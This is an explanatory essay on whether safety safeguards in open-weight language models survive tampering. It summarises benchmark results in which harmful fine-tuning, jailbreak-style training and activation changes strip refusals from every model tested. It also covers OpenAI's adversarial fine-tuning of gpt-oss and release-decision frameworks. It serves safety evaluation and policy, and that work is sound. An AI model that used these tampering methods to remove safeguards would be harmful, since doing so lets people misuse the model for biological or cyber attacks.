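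Developers are poorly placed to find the attack that breaks their own defence, because they would have fixed any weakness they had thought of. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes its method, TAR, as the first to prove robust under "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That wording is accurate, but TAR's developers chose the attacks used in the evaluation. Qi and colleagues could check the claim only because TAR's developers had published the protected model and their code. A developer who wants others to believe its result should give outside testers the same access before release, along with the attacks that failed.

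### Every model failed

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They used nine attacks:

- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data
- three kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data
- three kinds that combine harmful training data with jailbreak techniques
- one that alters the activations while the model runs.

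An automatic search made 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 in all.

Each of the 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. One of the jailbreak-style attacks was the most harmful attack on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker doesn't need the cleverest method. Changing the activations had fairly mild effects on the larger models.

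The makers' safety training had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after tampering. Qwen's finished models were slightly less harmful than their base models, while Llama's were slightly more harmful. The Llama base and finished models refused about equally often after tampering, but the finished ones seem to have written better answers. A more capable model can therefore get a worse score without being easier to tamper with.

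Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defence, including circuit breakers and TAR. CRL, a defence that extends circuit breakers, lowered the worst-case score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.87. It was more useful against accidents, reducing the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement, but its ability score before any attack was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Because TamperBench sets its ability floor relative to each model's starting score, an attack on TAR can count as a success even though the attacker ends up with a much weaker model.

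In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters each, producing another 21 defended models. With four of the defences, the average harm score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' ability from about 40 percent to less than 10 percent, yet the harm scores still averaged at least 0.70 under malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

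The defences did better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster for this case, the attacker's harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, every tuned version still reached a harm score of at least 0.82. Such defences could therefore help in the developer's fine-tuning service, but not with the free download.

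The hypothetical developer's model is much larger than these, but its size is unlikely to protect it. In smaller searches of 30 trials, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA on 64 examples brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

TamperBench has only 560 questions, so a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, which is large compared with a permitted drop of 4.5 points. Picking the highest of 40 results also tends to select a score that is high partly by chance. Neither problem could plausibly explain scores this high across every model. The more important limit is that Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that make a model refuse, so their results are not evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material, as with filtered training data or a missing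 module.

### Why counting steps misleads

Papers on tamper-resistant training often report how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. As noted earlier, developers report thousands of steps, while outside testers have found several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. Qi and colleagues quote a claim of up to 5,000 steps for TAR, ten times the length of the attacks described earlier.

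Both attacks are cheap despite the tenfold difference in steps. On the assumptions used earlier, 5,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $16, and 500 steps would cost $1.60.

The amount of computation in a step also varies. Four of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues list ran for 1,000 steps, but one used 32 examples per step instead of 64, so it took half the computation of the others. The learning rate matters even more, because many tiny steps can move the weights less than a few large ones. A developer could truthfully report that a safeguard withstood 10,000 steps, even though 50 steps at a better learning rate would have removed it.

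A more useful report would give the cost of the whole attack, including failed runs and the examples, and would show how the damage developed. *TamperTest* measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, and summarises the results in a single number, the tamper resistance integral. Two models might both end a 1,000-step attack with a harm score of 0.8, even though one model's safeguards failed at step 50 and the other's at step 900. The full record would show this difference, which a test at the end would miss, but it wouldn't show what the steps cost.

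### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models had published little testing of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that they tested comprehensively for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. OpenAI then did so for gpt-oss and published the results with the model in August.

OpenAI assumed a far stronger attacker than the academic tests do. Its attacker has technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

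One round of training rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. One copy was then trained further to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at breaking into computer systems. This further training matters because a well-funded attacker will try to improve such abilities as well as remove refusals.

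The strengthened model performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It also fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's best open model with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to what open models already made possible, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

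The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't give them the same extra training. It therefore probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users but not those of a downloaded model. OpenAI also used the training methods of 2025, and anyone with the weights can apply better ones later.

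### Turning a result into a decision

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI offers a way to use such results. Tse and colleagues assess a model by what someone could make it do after tampering, who could use it, and under what conditions. They weigh these factors against society's ability to withstand the harm, for instance through good computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and then place the model in one of three zones.

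| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from tampered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of their use |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms | Restricts access or widens it in stages, for example to vetted researchers first |
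| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological or cyber attacks | Suspends or postpones the release |

Given the TamperBench results, the invented developer should start its assessment by assuming that a downloader can remove the refusals, and should assess a copy without them. If that copy, after further training, is no better at hazardous biology or hacking than models people can already download, the release is probably green. If it is much better, more refusal training won't move the release out of yellow or red, but leaving the dangerous capability out of the model might.

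The framework gives no numbers for combining its factors and relies on an overall judgment, so two careful review boards could put the same model in different zones. Under the framework, developers should report the extra uncertainty from safeguards of unknown durability and repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as new training data or new tools.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of comparing each model with those already available. If each of ten releases is only 5 percent more capable than the last, each may look like a small addition, but together they raise capability by 63 percent. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of two years ago.

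### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example, although Z.AI staff helped write the framework. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it for this on practice tasks in controlled environments. Selected security partners got access first. Z.AI then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

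This delay lets defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. It doesn't make the safeguards more durable, and the partners' special access no longer matters once the weights are public. If the model was in the yellow zone on the first day, full release on the fourteenth is justified only if tests showed less danger than the company feared or defenders have repaired enough flaws in the meantime. A developer who plans a staged release should decide beforehand what result would stop it.

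Two weeks is also short for outside testing. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public (CAISI, 2026). An assessment completed after release can still warn people, but it is too late to affect the decision to release the model.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes all the gains to additional training. The company measured a 50 percent improvement on an internal benchmark. So two months after Z.AI published GLM-5.2, more training had produced a model that the company considered dangerous enough to delay. Few outsiders could match that training, but the result supports OpenAI's practice of testing what a model could do after further training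 as well as what it can do at release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting flaws. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, which is a reason to examine his argument separately from who makes it.

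### The dispute over weights whose safeguards won't last

Özcan and colleagues would release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its developer can effectively reduce the risks. If tampering can remove a model's refusals, they won't stop anyone determined to misuse it once its weights are published. A mistaken release is also permanent. When testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it couldn't have done that with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

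Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that releases are safe, because models keep getting more capable. Developers who wait for clear evidence of harm may get it only after the dangerous model is on thousands of computers.

Supporters of openness answer that withholding a model also does harm, and that releasing it should be compared with a world in which it stays closed but others remain available. If a criminal can already download something equally good, withholding one more model prevents little harm. But a hospital loses a model it could run on its own premises, security staff lose a tool they could adapt to their own systems, and researchers can't examine the model's weights to check the developer's claims. Tse and colleagues also count the spread of power beyond a few companies and countries as a benefit of openness.

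Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative may move the risk instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Organisations elsewhere depend on open models or foreign services, and if they lose the open models, they may turn to informal, unsupervised channels. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

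That evidence shows that people get around restrictions on chips and office software, but a model whose weights never leave the developer is harder to smuggle. Gomes's stronger argument is that fine-tuning also removes the safeguards of closed models, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the company still controls the training and can withdraw the fine-tuned copy. Gomes prefers chips that enforce safety rules, but hardly anyone has such hardware yet.

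Both sides can accept the same test results and still disagree about release, because they make different guesses about what attackers would otherwise use and how fast defenders can benefit. Those guesses should differ by subject. Few honest users need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, and society can't protect itself against a new disease as quickly as a company can fix a program. The case for withholding a model is therefore strong in biology if tampering or further training gives it abilities that no downloadable model yet has.

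In cybersecurity, defenders use the same skills as attackers, so keeping a model closed permanently also denies help to many defenders. Delaying release makes more sense, if the delay is long enough for defenders to install fixes and not just find the flaws. If the hypothetical developer's model, with its safeguards removed, would be the best downloadable hacking tool, the developer should first give access to vetted defenders and decide when to release the weights based on how much they have fixed. If the model without safeguards gives new help with biological weapons, the developer should withhold the weights and retrain without the hazardous material before offering a download.
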